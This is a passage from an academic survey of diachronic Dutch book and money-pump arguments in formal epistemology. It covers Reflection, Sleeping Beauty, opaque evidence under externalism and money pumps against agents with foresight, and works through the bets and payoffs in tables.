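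Skyrms and Isaac Levi disagreed about whether a diachronic Dutch book proves anything, even against an agent who has a rule for revising her beliefs. Levi argued, as Rabinowicz reports, that in the morning the agent can only predict what she will choose in the afternoon, not control it. She never has the option of refusing the whole series at any one time, so she never chooses an option that is worse than another available to her. This holds even in Skyrms's version, where the bookmaker makes the later offer whatever she did earlier. Levi compared her loss to a tax, and being liable to a tax is not irrational. Rabinowicz replies that we can give her the power to settle the whole series in advance and suppose that she doesn't use it. She is then in the same position as an agent who is offered three bets at the same time and accepts them one by one, when she could have refused them all.

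Their disagreement affects what it means for an agent to have no rule for revising her beliefs. If she can settle in the morning how she will respond in the afternoon, then a rule is a plan, and she may decline to make one. If Levi is right, in the morning she can only forecast her later credences, and she can do that without adopting a plan. A bookmaker can sometimes build a book from the forecast alone.

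### Bets on one's own future credence

*Reflection* is the principle that one's present credence in A, given that one's future credence in A will be k, should be k. Van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 and supported it with a diachronic Dutch book. In Rabinowicz's slightly different version, one's present credence in A, given that one's future credence in A will be *at most* k, should also be at most k.

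Suppose an agent suspects that somebody is going to brainwash her into doubting A. Let E be the proposition that her credence in A will later be at most 1/2. She has credence 1/5 in E. If E does come true, she thinks, the reason will be the brainwashing and not anything about A, so her present credence in A given E is 3/4. This violates Reflection, and the bookmaker makes her these offers:

- Now, he sells her a bet on E that costs 1 and pays 5.
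- Also now, he sells her a conditional bet on A given E that costs 15 and pays 20.
- Later, if E is true, he pays her 10 for a bet on A that pays 20.

| What happens | Bet on E, bought for 1 | Conditional bet on A, bought for 15 | Later bet on A, sold for 10 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and A | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| E and not A | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| Not E | −1 | void | no offer | −1 |

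This is the Lewis–Teller book with the direction reversed. The agent buys at 15 and sells at 10. The bet on E has the difference of 5 as its prize, and her sure loss is a fifth of that, or 1. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what evidence she will receive or whether she has a rule for dealing with it. E is itself a proposition about her later price, and if it is true, her credence will have fallen from 3/4 to 1/2 or less. E therefore tells him which way her credence will move and the least it will move. If it fell to 0.3, he could pay her only 6 for the later bet, and she would lose 5.

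An agent with no rule can also avoid this book if her present credences, on the supposition that she will later have a particular set of credences, always match that set. Every later bet that she finds fair is then also fair by her present credences on the same supposition, so Skyrms's reasoning applies again. Van Fraassen could therefore let an agent do without rules while still requiring her to satisfy Reflection.

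The bookmaker has to act on the agent's later credence, and Rescorla objects that people have no infallible access to one another's credences. Suppose E comes true but the bookmaker doesn't notice, and so never makes the later offer. The agent then keeps the two bets she has already bought, and gains 9 if A is true.

In Rabinowicz's version, though, the bookmaker doesn't need to know her credence when he offers the later bet. He can offer 10 for it whether or not E is true. If her choices follow her credences, she will accept when E is true and refuse when it is false. This doesn't work for van Fraassen's original version, which concerns a credence of exactly k, because someone whose credence is well above k would also be glad to buy at k, and might win.

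The standing offer still relies on her choices following her credences. Rescorla argues that people can be wrong about their own credences too, like a defense attorney who is nearly sure that his client is guilty but has talked himself into thinking otherwise. An agent who misjudged her credence might turn down an offer that was fair given her actual credence. De Finetti rules this out by defining credences in terms of betting rates, but it can happen if credences are states of mind that usually but not always guide betting.

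### Sensible people who lose

Reflection requires people to trust their future selves completely, and they often have good reason not to. David Christensen's best-known example, which Briggs retells in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), is a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you think there is a 1/5 chance that somebody will slip you the drug, and that you will become this confident only if they do. Your present credence that you can fly, given that you will have that confidence, is, say, 0.01. The two credences differ by 0.98, so a bookmaker using bets with $100 prizes can guarantee that you lose $19.60, even though nothing is wrong with your present opinions.

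Forgetting is enough to expose an agent to a sure loss. In an example from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Now you would pay $99 for a bet that pays $100 if tonight's dinner is spaghetti, but after forgetting you will sell it back for $10, losing $89. Since you are certain to forget, the bookmaker doesn't need a side bet on whether you will.

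Christensen concluded that diachronic books don't reveal irrationality, because a person's beliefs at different times need not agree any more than two people's beliefs do. A bookmaker can also take a sure profit from a husband and wife who disagree. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because reasoning and planning depend on some coherence between a person's earlier and later beliefs. If someone manages her beliefs well, her beliefs over time will cohere better than those of two strangers. Briggs therefore tries to separate the books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. The distinction doesn't depend on timing, since a person who merely suspects that her present credences violate additivity can face a Dutch book whose bets are all offered at once.

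Under Briggs's test, an agent is incoherent if the bets that her actual credences lead her to accept would lose in every possible situation, including situations in which she has other credences. An agent who violates additivity is incoherent because her three bets lose in all of them. If nobody brainwashes the agent who fears brainwashing, she makes only the two early bets and loses 1. But if her credence had fallen and A was true, those same two bets would have brought her 9. Her bets don't lose in every possible situation, so by this test she is only self-doubting.

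The test counts the agent at the racetrack as incoherent, though the same reasoning might seem to excuse her. If the track is dry, she makes only the morning bets and loses $2, but on a wet track those two bets would have won her $58 if Juniper lost. Briggs excludes the wet-track case by assuming, as Lewis did, that the agent can't be mistaken about her evidence, and by considering only situations in which what she has learned is true. She has learned that the track is dry, and she loses $2 in every situation with a dry track.

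That assumption is the weak point. Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Book Arguments*, objects that the test's standard for coherence is too strict and that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Rescorla explains that the problem arises when the agent will correctly learn whether her credence has fallen. Only situations consistent with what she learns then count, and she loses in all of them. A person with excellent reasons to fear the drug would count as incoherent simply because she was going to be well informed about its effect on her. The objection seems decisive against the test as it stands.

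Mahtani later proposed that a set of bets is a real Dutch book only if the agent loses under every interpretation of the non-logical words. By this test, people who violate Reflection can't be Dutch-booked for it, but the test leaves open whether Lewis's book succeeds. Rescorla rejects the proposal because people bet on what a sentence means, not on its words, so a bet on another proposition the same words might have expressed is a different bet.

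Briggs's other suggestion still holds even though the test fails. An agent should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Otherwise, she should correct for the error she expects. Briggs illustrates this with Patrick Maher's example of a magician, Persi, who may know how a fair coin has landed. You are 90% sure that he knows and will tell you the truth, and otherwise you expect him to guess. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he tells you. Your current credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95, which is 0.9 for the chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 0.1. Since you are 50% confident that he will say heads, a bookmaker can use the 0.05 gap between this credence and your future certainty to take $2.50 from you on bets with $100 prizes. You would still be wrong to give up the correction.

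Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, doubts that there is a principled distinction between ordinary and diachronic Dutch books. He borrows the term "Byzantine failure" from computer science, where it means that a faulty component sends out arbitrary values that the rest of the system can't detect or correct. In his view, an agent's incoherence at one time, her incoherence over time and disagreement between equally competent people all come from such failures. An agent free of them would be ideally rational in a very strong sense, but Miller does not think humans have to meet that ideal. Identifying this common cause does little to settle what someone who expects such a failure should believe beforehand, which is the question Christensen's example raises.

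### When the evidence may be false

Lewis's argument assumes that the agent learns only truths, but Rescorla drops this assumption. Suppose the agent and the bookmaker both become certain that the track is wet when it is dry. The agent loses $2 on the side bet and the conditional bet is void, but she has also paid $60 for an ordinary bet on Juniper. If Juniper wins, she comes out $38 ahead, so the original book no longer guarantees a loss.

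Rescorla repairs the argument by making the afternoon bet conditional as well and having the bookmaker offer it whatever he and the agent have come to believe. She pays $60 for a bet on Juniper that is void if the track is in fact dry. If she is certain that the track is dry, she expects to get her money back and has no objection to the bet, and paying her a cent would give her a reason to take it. She now loses $2 whether the track is wet or dry and whatever either of them believes about it. The bookmaker no longer has to be right about the evidence, but he still has to know in the morning which way believing that the track is wet would move her credence.

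According to Rescorla, the Dutch book for Reflection cannot be repaired in a similar way. Skyrms's result extends to agents who may learn falsehoods. If such agents have coherent credences and conditionalize, no series of bets guarantees them a loss, even though some of them violate Reflection.

Van Fraassen (1995), who by then was defending Reflection without Dutch books, argued that nobody could conditionalize and still violate it. Jonathan Weisberg replied that the argument works only for an agent who is certain that she will conditionalize and certain that she will know her own credences. Suppose the agent who fears brainwashing becomes certain that her credence in A is now at most 1/2. If she conditionalizes on this, her credence in A becomes 3/4, which makes what she conditionalized on false. If she can learn only truths, she can't conditionalize in this case, and Lewis's book works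 against her. If she can make mistakes, she can conditionalize and end up with a false belief about her own credence.

Rescorla's conclusion also depends on requiring a sure loss to be certain from the agent's own point of view. Someone who has credence 0.2 that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both names for Venus) may bet against it at those odds. She can't possibly win, but because she doesn't know that, Rescorla denies that she is open to a sure loss. By the same standard, the Reflection book doesn't guarantee a loss for an agent who thinks she might misread her own credences, because she can see ways for it to fail. Rescorla grants that a book could probably succeed against someone who knows her own credences perfectly and rules out any chance of error, but doubts that any such person exists.

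The extended theorem protects only agents who conditionalize, and Rescorla leaves aside cases of memory loss. The spaghetti eater will not conditionalize, and neither will someone who has taken LSQ if the drug raises her confidence beyond what her evidence supports. A bookmaker who shares their expectations can still take their money. Maher observed, however, that an agent violates Reflection when she suspects that such a change is coming, and violates Conditionalization only when it happens. To protect herself in advance, the person who fears LSQ would have to become nearly certain that she can fly, on the supposition that somebody is about to drug her.

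## When the exploiter knows something the agent does not

The equal-information rule keeps an agent's losses to a better-informed bookmaker from counting against her credences. Without it, any opinion about a coin toss other than certainty of the actual result would be faulty, because a bookmaker who had already seen the coin could exploit it. The rule is harder to state exactly than this example suggests, because an exploiter can use private information to decide when to make an offer as well as what to offer, and because an agent may be unsure what information she has.

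The physicist Christopher Fuchs disagrees, writing in his correspondence that nothing in the betting set-up obliges the parties to share information. The 2002 physics paper *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* also denies that the Dutch book argument is about a contest, and says the bookmaker's only role is to reveal inconsistencies in the bettor's behavior. Both points are right about a fixed package of bets, such as the three on A, B and "A or B". But the bookmaker who has seen the coin reveals no inconsistency, since he is sure to win only because he looks before choosing which bets to sell.

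The rule should therefore restrict the exploiter's offers and leave his knowledge alone. A scheme counts against the agent only if it meets two conditions:

- *Same offers.* Hold fixed what the agent knows at a given moment and vary everything else. The offer she receives, or the lack of one, must stay the same.
- *Sure loss.* She must lose in every state of the world that she could not rule out at the start.

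The bookmaker who has seen the coin meets the sure-loss condition but not the same-offers condition. If he sold the bet on tails without looking, he would meet the same-offers condition, but the agent would win half the time.

"Everything else" also includes facts about the agent herself, such as a habit of overreacting to rain that she doesn't know she has. In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) similarly argue that a bookmaker with no superior knowledge can exploit someone who violates Reflection only if that person knows the credences that violate it. The bookmaker in the Lewis–Teller book makes the afternoon offer only if the track is wet, but the agent knows by then that it is wet, so the book passes.

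### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a good test of the rule because the bookmaker can gain an advantage just by knowing what day it is. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. She never remembers an earlier awakening, and nothing in the room shows her which day it is. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

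*Halfers* answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake up whichever way the coin landed. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock described a Dutch book against each answer, and Conitzer gives the details.

In the Dutch book against thirders, Beauty pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on heads. On Monday she pays 20 for a bet that returns 30 on tails, which is a fair price if her credence in tails is 2/3.

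| Book against thirders | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: bet on heads | +15 | −15 |
| Monday: bet on tails | −20 | +10 |
| Beauty's total | −5 | −5 |

The bookmaker has to know that it is Monday. If he offered the bet on tails at every awakening, Beauty would buy it twice when the coin lands tails and finish 5 ahead. She doesn't know the day, so the scheme fails the same-offers condition. Hitchcock presented the scheme to make this point.

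In the Dutch book against halfers, Sleeping Beauty pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on tails. Then, each time she wakes, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads.

| Book against halfers | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: bet on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday: bet on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday: bet on heads | asleep | −10 |
| Beauty's total | −5 | −5 |

This bookmaker makes the same offer at each awakening and never needs to know the day. As Hitchcock points out, he can sleep and wake when Beauty does, with the same gaps in his memory.

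The scheme against thirders would still be unfair by Conitzer's requirement if the bookmaker didn't know what day it was but somebody else kept him out of the room on Tuesdays. The same-offers condition therefore concerns the offers Beauty receives, not the exploiter's reasons for making them.

A bookmaker whose scheme depends on private information can also make it fair by sharing that information with the agent. Kai Draper and Joel Pust proposed a book in which Beauty is told that it is Monday before the bookmaker offers her a bet that day, so both of them know the day. Many halfers would then raise their credence in heads to 2/3. With stakes like Hitchcock's, the bookmaker could sell such a halfer a bet on tails for 15 on Sunday and a bet on heads for 20 on Monday, each paying 30 if it wins, and she would lose 5 either way. The book fails only against "double-halfers", who keep a credence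 of 1/2 after hearing that it is Monday.

### Offers as evidence

If the offers depend on something the agent doesn't know, she can learn about it from the offers. A thirder who knows that the bet on tails comes only on Mondays can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then falls to 1/2, so the bet is worth only 15 to her and she refuses to pay 20 for it.

If she suspects the scheme but isn't sure of it, she is only partly protected. Suppose she thinks the bookmaker is equally likely to make this offer only on Mondays or at every awakening. When she receives it, a Monday after heads and a Monday after tails are equally likely, and a Tuesday after tails is half as likely as either. Her credence in tails is therefore 3/5, and she will pay up to 18. Any price above 15 gives a bookmaker who knows the day a profit on both heads and tails, so he can charge her 18 and make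 a sure 3 even though she has reasoned well.

Conitzer's check removes this uncertainty by telling the agent the entire strategy at the outset. If the offers satisfy the same-offers condition, she can't learn anything from receiving one, even when she knows the strategy.

If an agent still loses after a full briefing, the bookmaker has used no private information. But if she escapes, that doesn't prove he was relying on any, because she might just have added up the bets and refused the package.

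### A book that survives full disclosure

Hitchcock's book against halfers satisfies the equal-information rule, but it works only if Beauty follows *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what the agent should expect, supposing she does it. As Draper and Pust pointed out, a halfer who follows evidential decision theory assumes that if the coin landed tails, she buys the bet on heads at both awakenings or at neither. She therefore sees buying as an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20, so she declines.

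Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from Dutch books, implicitly assuming that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Some philosophers conclude that betting odds differ from credences in such cases. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, rejects that conclusion but also denies that a halfer's vulnerability to a Dutch book shows that she is irrational.

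Conitzer's own book drops Briggs's assumption. Beauty now wakes on both days, again without remembering the earlier awakening, and two fair coins determine the color of her room. The first coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. The second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. Just before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a bet for 20 that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". During the experiment, he offers a bet only when she wakes in a white or black room. Each time, he sells her a bet for 24 that returns 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

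| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment: bet on "grey" | +22 | −20 |
| Monday: bet on "opposite" | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday: bet on "opposite" | no offer | +9 |
| Beauty's total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to come, Monday with a black room to come, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should agree that each has probability 1/3, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. On causal decision theory, the bet on "opposite" is worth 22 to her, so she won't pay 24. On evidential decision theory, buying it in a white room is strong evidence that she also buys it in a black one, since the two situations are symmetric. She therefore expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, which averages to a gain of 4, so she buys.

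Before the experiment, she would have calculated that always buying this bet loses her 3 on average. Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased sample. In the white room, she considers her purchases in black rooms, but she has already ruled out the case in which a black room comes before a grey one, which is the only case in which buying in a black room loses money.

The offers depend on the color of the room, which Beauty can see, so she learns nothing more from receiving one. Hearing the bookmaker's plan beforehand does not change her calculation either. The Dutch book therefore passes Conitzer's check.

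An evidential decision theorist could escape the Dutch book by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer imagines a brain scan showing that separate parts of her brain make the two decisions, which would justify the refusal. But the scan might instead show that color has no influence on her decisions, and the book only has to work in some case like that. It also works if she is only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms. This reply seems right, though the book is an argument only against using evidential decision theory for choices that resemble one's own other choices. Conitzer allows that one might restrict the theory to cases where an act is evidence about something else, such as a brain lesion or another party's prediction. A version with two people who share an account also works, but it raises further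 questions about groups with divided information.

### Agents who cannot tell what they have learned

The same-offers condition holds fixed what the agent knows. But according to *externalists* about evidence, she may learn something without being able to tell that she has, because what she learns can depend on facts outside her. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, calls evidence *transparent* if the agent is certain in advance that she will learn it exactly when it is true, and *opaque* otherwise. The usual Dutch book argument for Conditionalization covers only transparent evidence.

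In *Externalism and the Value of Information*, Das imagines someone about to look at a wall that is crimson, rusty red or cardinal red. She can tell crimson from cardinal, but she can't tell rusty red from either. If the wall is crimson, she learns only that it isn't cardinal, and if it is cardinal, she learns only that it isn't crimson. If it is rusty red, she learns nothing. Before she looks, her credences are 0.1 for crimson, 0.8 for rusty red and 0.1 for cardinal.

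After looking, she can accept a gamble that wins $100 if the wall is rusty red and loses $450 if it isn't. Before looking, she would refuse it because she would expect to lose $10. If the wall is crimson or cardinal, looking raises her credence in rusty red to 8/9, and she accepts. If it is rusty red, her credence stays at 0.8, and she refuses. So she takes the gamble exactly when it loses.

One more bet makes her lose in every case. Call the three shades states 1, 2 and 3, and suppose for simplicity they are equally likely. In state 1 she learns only that the state is 1 or 2, in state 2 she learns nothing new, and in state 3 she learns only that it is 2 or 3. She conditionalizes on whatever she learns. Before she looks, the bookmaker buys from her, for $25, a bet that pays $75 in state 2, which is a fair price at her credence of 1/3. After she looks, he always offers to sell her, for $49,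 a bet that pays $100 in state 2.

| State | Her later credence in state 2 | Early bet, sold for $25 | Later bet, offered for $49 | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$25 | buys, −$49 | −$24 |
| 2 | 1/3 | −$50 | refuses | −$50 |
| 3 | 1/2 | +$25 | buys, −$49 | −$24 |

The bookmaker makes the same offers in every state, so he doesn't have to look at the wall or find out what she has learned. He could describe the whole plan to her beforehand without revealing which state they are in. She could also draw up the table herself before looking, and she would see from it that she badly violates Reflection, because state 2 is impossible if her later credence in it is 1/2.

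### Learning from one's own willingness to bet

Her own inclinations seem to give her a further clue, because she is inclined to buy the later bet only in states 1 and 3. If she notices that she is inclined to buy, she can conclude that the state is not 2 and refuse. If she notices that she is inclined to refuse, she can conclude that the state is 2 and buy. She would then finish $25 ahead in states 1 and 3 and $1 ahead in state 2.

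An externalist can answer that this changes the example, because someone who could read her own inclinations would know more than {1, 2} in state 1, and the example stipulates that she doesn't. That stipulation is hard to accept for a person handing over $49, since people usually notice what they are buying, even though they can misjudge their credences. The three-state book is therefore weak as an argument about people who can observe their own choices.

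Das considers the objection that agents are always certain of their own preferences. He replies that even with that certainty, free information can make an agent's choices worse. An example in Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* shows how. An object in a room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. The room is either lit, so visitors can see the object's color but not its shape, or dark, so they can feel its shape but not see its color. A reliable friend tells the agent that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical.

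Suppose her credence in each of the three possibilities is 1/3. If she learns either that the object is green or that it is spherical, her credence in a green sphere rises to 1/2. The bookmaker pays her $20 for a bet that returns $60 if the object is a green sphere, and after her visit he sells it back to her for $30. She loses $10 in every case. She is willing to buy back the bet whatever she has learned, so she can infer nothing from her willingness.

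She could still avoid being exploited if she knew which of the two things she had learned. Suppose a green sphere is equally likely to be in a lit room and in a dark one. A green cube can only be in a lit room, because in a dark one she might have learned that it was a cube. So if she finds the room lit and the object green, she should consider a cube twice as likely as a sphere. Her credence in a green sphere stays at 1/3, and she won't pay $30. The reasoning resembles that in the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant has to consider why the host opened one door rather than another.

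This makes the example less convincing as a case of opaque evidence, since people normally notice whether they are looking at an object or feeling it. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent's evidence depends on a background theory. Her experience shows whether e is true if the theory is true, but shows nothing about e if the theory is false. All she can learn for certain is either "if the theory is true, so is e" or "if the theory is true, e is false". Both statements hold automatically if the theory is false, so conditionalizing on either one raises her credence that the theory is false. She can therefore predict before any experiment that she will lose confidence in it.

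### Whose evidence the offers may follow

Gallow considers the objection that the bookmaker would have to know which of the two things the agent had learned, even though she doesn't know this herself. He answers that the bookmaker needs only dispositions like hers. She is disposed to change her credences when she learns something, whether or not she can tell that she has learned it, and the bookmaker can be disposed to make an offer in the same circumstances. Gallow compares this to being disposed to get a headache after eating MSG without being able to tell whether one has eaten any.

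His own book doesn't need this defense, because the agent's credence in a green sphere goes up whichever thing she learns. The bookmaker can therefore always ask the lower of her two possible later prices and still profit. But the defense would permit other books that look unfair.

In another of Das's examples, an agent is 99% confident that a wall is red. If it is red, she will learn that it is. If it is white, a red light will fool her and she will learn nothing. An exploiter who must make the same offers in both cases cannot guarantee her a loss. This follows from a theorem by the economist John Geanakoplos, which Das cites. The theorem covers cases in which the agent's evidence is always true, she can always recognize the evidence she has, and two possible pieces of evidence can overlap only when one entails the other.

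Now suppose the bookmaker's offers depend on her evidence. Beforehand he sells her, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $50 if the wall is white. If she then does not learn that the wall is red, he sells her, for $98, a bet that pays $100 if it is red. Otherwise he offers nothing more. She loses 50 cents if the wall is red and $48.50 if it is white.

By Gallow's standard, the bookmaker in this example has no unfair advantage, since his offers depend only on the agent's evidence. But he makes the second offer only when the wall is white, so if she knew his plan, she would infer the wall's color from the offer and refuse it. The same-offers condition should therefore require the same offers whenever she can tell the same things about her situation, not just whenever she has the same evidence. This makes no difference when evidence is transparent, but when it is opaque, the stricter version rules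 out the red-light book while still allowing the three-state book and Gallow's, whose offers do not change.

### Whether the agent should update differently

The three-state agent would have avoided her loss by updating on the fact that she had learned {1, 2}, since she learns that only in state 1. Matthias Hild, whom *Accurate Updating* credits with introducing the general rule, proposed in 1998 that on learning E, one should conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned E. Hild calls this auto-epistemic conditionalization, and Das calls it metaconditionalization. Zendejas Medina reports that Hild showed no other plan for responding to what one learns is safe from Dutch books when evidence may be opaque. Miriam Schoenfield later showed that the rule also maximizes expected accuracy.

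Hild used a case like Gallow's to show that Conditionalization conflicts with Reflection. An agent with credence 1/3 in a green sphere knows that she will soon have credence 1/2, so Reflection requires her to have credence 1/2 now. But if she did, she would expect her credence to rise to 2/3, and if she started at 2/3, she would expect it to rise to 4/5. She can satisfy both principles only by becoming certain, before learning anything, either that the object is a green sphere or that it isn't.

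Gallow finds infinitely many safe ways to respond in such a case, which seems to contradict the claim that Hild's rule is the only safe plan. The difference probably comes from whether the agent has credences about which evidence she will get. If a green sphere would certainly be in a lit room, her credence in a green sphere should be 1/2 on learning "green" and 0 on learning "spherical". If there is an even chance that it would be in a lit room, her credence should be 1/3 on learning either. If she has no view about the chances and the bookmaker can't bet with her on them, he cannot exploit her as long as her response fits some possible view of them.

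Hild's rule requires the person looking at the wall to become certain whether it is rusty red or crimson, even though she can't tell the two apart. An externalist will say that she doesn't have the information to follow the rule. In *Conditionalization and not Knowing that One Knows* (2014), Bronfman also concludes that Conditionalization goes wrong in cases where someone learns something without being in a position to know that she has learned it.

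Gallow draws a different conclusion from comparing two visitors to the room. A friend tells one visitor that she will learn whether the object is green or blue. If she learns that it is green, she can safely raise her credence in a green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2. The other visitor expects to learn either "green" or "spherical". If she plans to make the same change on learning "green", and a matching one on learning "spherical", a bookmaker can exploit her. Suppose both visitors learn "green", having started with the same credences about the object. If the right response depends only on prior credences and evidence, they should respond alike, and a rational person can then be open to a sure loss. To rule that out, the right response must also depend on what else they might have learned. Gallow concludes that the Dutch book argument for Conditionalization is invalid, because anyone who accepts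 Conditionalization as usually understood has to reject one of the argument's premises.

In a talk to the Jowett Society (2018), Das described two conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for an updating plan to be safe from diachronic Dutch books. Roughly, the agent must be certain what her evidence is, and she must not be able to carry out an inquiry that is guaranteed to raise her credence in a chosen proposition. Gallow's visitor can carry out such an inquiry with a green sphere. Das argued that externalists must accept that conditionalizers violate one or both conditions in some situations. In *Externalism and exploitability* (2022), Das takes the conflict to cast doubt on using diachronic Dutch books to justify any updating plan.

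Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* instead advises externalists to give up Conditionalization, because it would let people raise their confidence in a proposition as high as they liked, whether or not it was true. Gallow's replacement rule allows for the chance that an agent will fail to follow her plan correctly. Zendejas Medina notes that this rule gives the same answers as Hild's for an ideal agent who is certain to follow her plan.

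Zendejas Medina defends both externalism and Conditionalization. He argues that someone can rationally fail to carry out an earlier plan if she can't tell that it applies. A poker player may correctly decide that she should raise if she has the best hand, but if she has it and can't tell, she isn't irrational for failing to raise. Similarly, someone may have an excellent plan for what to do if she learns {1, 2}, but when she learns it, she may be unable to tell that this is what she has learned. She does know that the state is 1 or 2, so she should follow her best plan for *that* being true, which is to conditionalize on it.

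On this view, the three-state agent is rational and still loses in every state. Like the coin bettor, she loses because she lacks information, but the bookmaker lacks it too. So an externalist can accept that the bookmaker has kept to the equal-information rule and still deny that the agent's loss shows any irrationality. The externalist must then give up the idea that a sure loss is the agent's own fault whenever the bookmaker keeps to the rule.

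## Money pumps against agents who know the offers in advance

The academic with circular preferences lost $60 because she took the dean's offers one at a time. In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person in her position could see where the trades were leading and stop. Such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders", Schick wrote, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes in *Money Pump with Foresight*. The equal-information rule gives the objection its force, because once she knows the dean's plan, she seems to have an easy way to avoid the loss.

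An agent has *foresight* if she knows the offers in advance and takes them into account. By the end of the 1990s, many writers had come to think that foresight was enough to protect agents with circular preferences from money pumps. Whether foresight is enough depends on what the exploiter does when the agent refuses an offer, and on how the agent makes decisions that are spread over time.

### The standard pump

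The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full professorship. Suppose the dean charges her $20 for the last trade and nothing for the others. She would rather pay $20 and be a full professor than keep the associate post, but she would rather be an assistant professor and pay nothing than be a full professor and pay $20. The dean stops making offers as soon as she turns one down.

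```
Starts as full professor
1. Become assistant professor?
   no  → full professor
   yes → 2. Become associate professor?
            no  → assistant professor
            yes → 3. Pay $20 to become full professor?
                     no  → associate professor
                     yes → full professor, $20 poorer
```

*Backward induction* means predicting one's last choice first and using each prediction to settle the choice before it. If the academic held the associate post, she would pay the $20 to become a full professor again. So if she accepted that post while she was an assistant professor, she would end up as a full professor with $20 less. She likes that less than staying an assistant professor, so she would refuse. The dean's opening offer therefore amounts to a choice between remaining a full professor and becoming an assistant professor for good, and she accepts it. She trades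 once, pays nothing, and has a post she prefers to her old one.

The same holds for longer pumps of this kind. As Rabinowicz points out, an agent who refuses the opening offer keeps what she has. If she accepts it, she has correctly predicted where the trades will end, so she must prefer that result to what she started with.

Besides knowing the offers, she has to know her own preferences, expect them to stay the same and work out how she will act on them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a *naive* agent, who considers every possible outcome, picks one she likes and starts working towards it without asking whether she will stop there. A naive academic might aim for the associate post. After she accepts the two trades that get her there, the dean offers her the full professorship for $20. She can no longer have it for free and prefers it to the associate post, so she pays. She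 knew about this offer from the start but did not predict that she would accept it.

### An exploiter who repeats his offers

Edward McClennen argued in 1990, and Rabinowicz in 1995, that backward induction stops the money pump. Two years later, Rabinowicz found a pump that it doesn't stop. In this pump, the exploiter is *persistent*, meaning that he repeats any offer the agent refuses at the next stage.

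Suppose the dean will make three offers. Each time, he offers the academic the post that follows her current one in the cycle. Her first two answers determine which post she holds when he makes the final offer.

| First two answers | Post she then holds | Final offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Associate | Full, for $20 | Full, $20 poorer | Associate |
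| Yes, no | Assistant | Associate | Associate | Assistant |
| No, yes | Assistant | Associate | Associate | Assistant |
| No, no | Full | Assistant | Assistant | Full |

In every row, she prefers the result of accepting the final offer, and she knows that no more offers will follow. So she would accept it whatever she had done before.

If she accepted the first offer, accepting the second leads to the full professorship with $20 less, and refusing it leads to the associate post. She prefers to be a full professor, so she would accept. If she refused the first offer, accepting the second leads to the associate post and refusing it leads to the assistant post, so she would accept here too.

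She will accept the second and third offers whether or not she accepts the first. If she accepts the first, she will end up a full professor, $20 poorer. If she refuses it, she will end up an associate professor. She prefers the full professorship even at that price, so she makes all three trades and pays $20 for the contract she had at the start.

Refusing an offer no longer protects the academic, because the offers continue. She could keep her contract without paying only by refusing three times, and she knows that she won't. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) makes the same point with an ice-cream seller. A customer who declines to swap her pint of vanilla can't be sure of keeping it, because she may accept the same swap later.

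Rabinowicz proves the result for any number of goods and any number of trips around the cycle. At each stage, the agent expects to accept every later offer. If she accepts the current offer, she will therefore make one more trade in total than if she refuses it, and she always prefers the result of one more trade. The proof assumes only that the fees never grow large enough to reverse her preferences.

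### The same repair for Dutch books

Patrick Maher, drawing on Isaac Levi, raised an objection like Schick's against diachronic Dutch books: an agent who foresees the Dutch book will refuse the early bets, and the bookmaker will then stop offering bets. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, asked why the bookmaker should stop.

The racetrack example shows that refusing the morning bets doesn't help the woman if the bookmaker stays. Her credence that Juniper will win on a wet track is 0.5, but she knows it will rise to 0.6 if the track turns out wet. If she bets in the morning and again in the afternoon, she is certain to lose $2. If she refuses the morning bets and the track is wet, which she thinks has a 1/5 chance, the bookmaker will still offer her a $100 bet on Juniper for $60, and she knows that she will buy it. By her morning credences, that bet is worth only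 $50 on a wet track. Refusing therefore leaves her with a 1/5 chance of losing $10 on average, so her expected loss is also $2.

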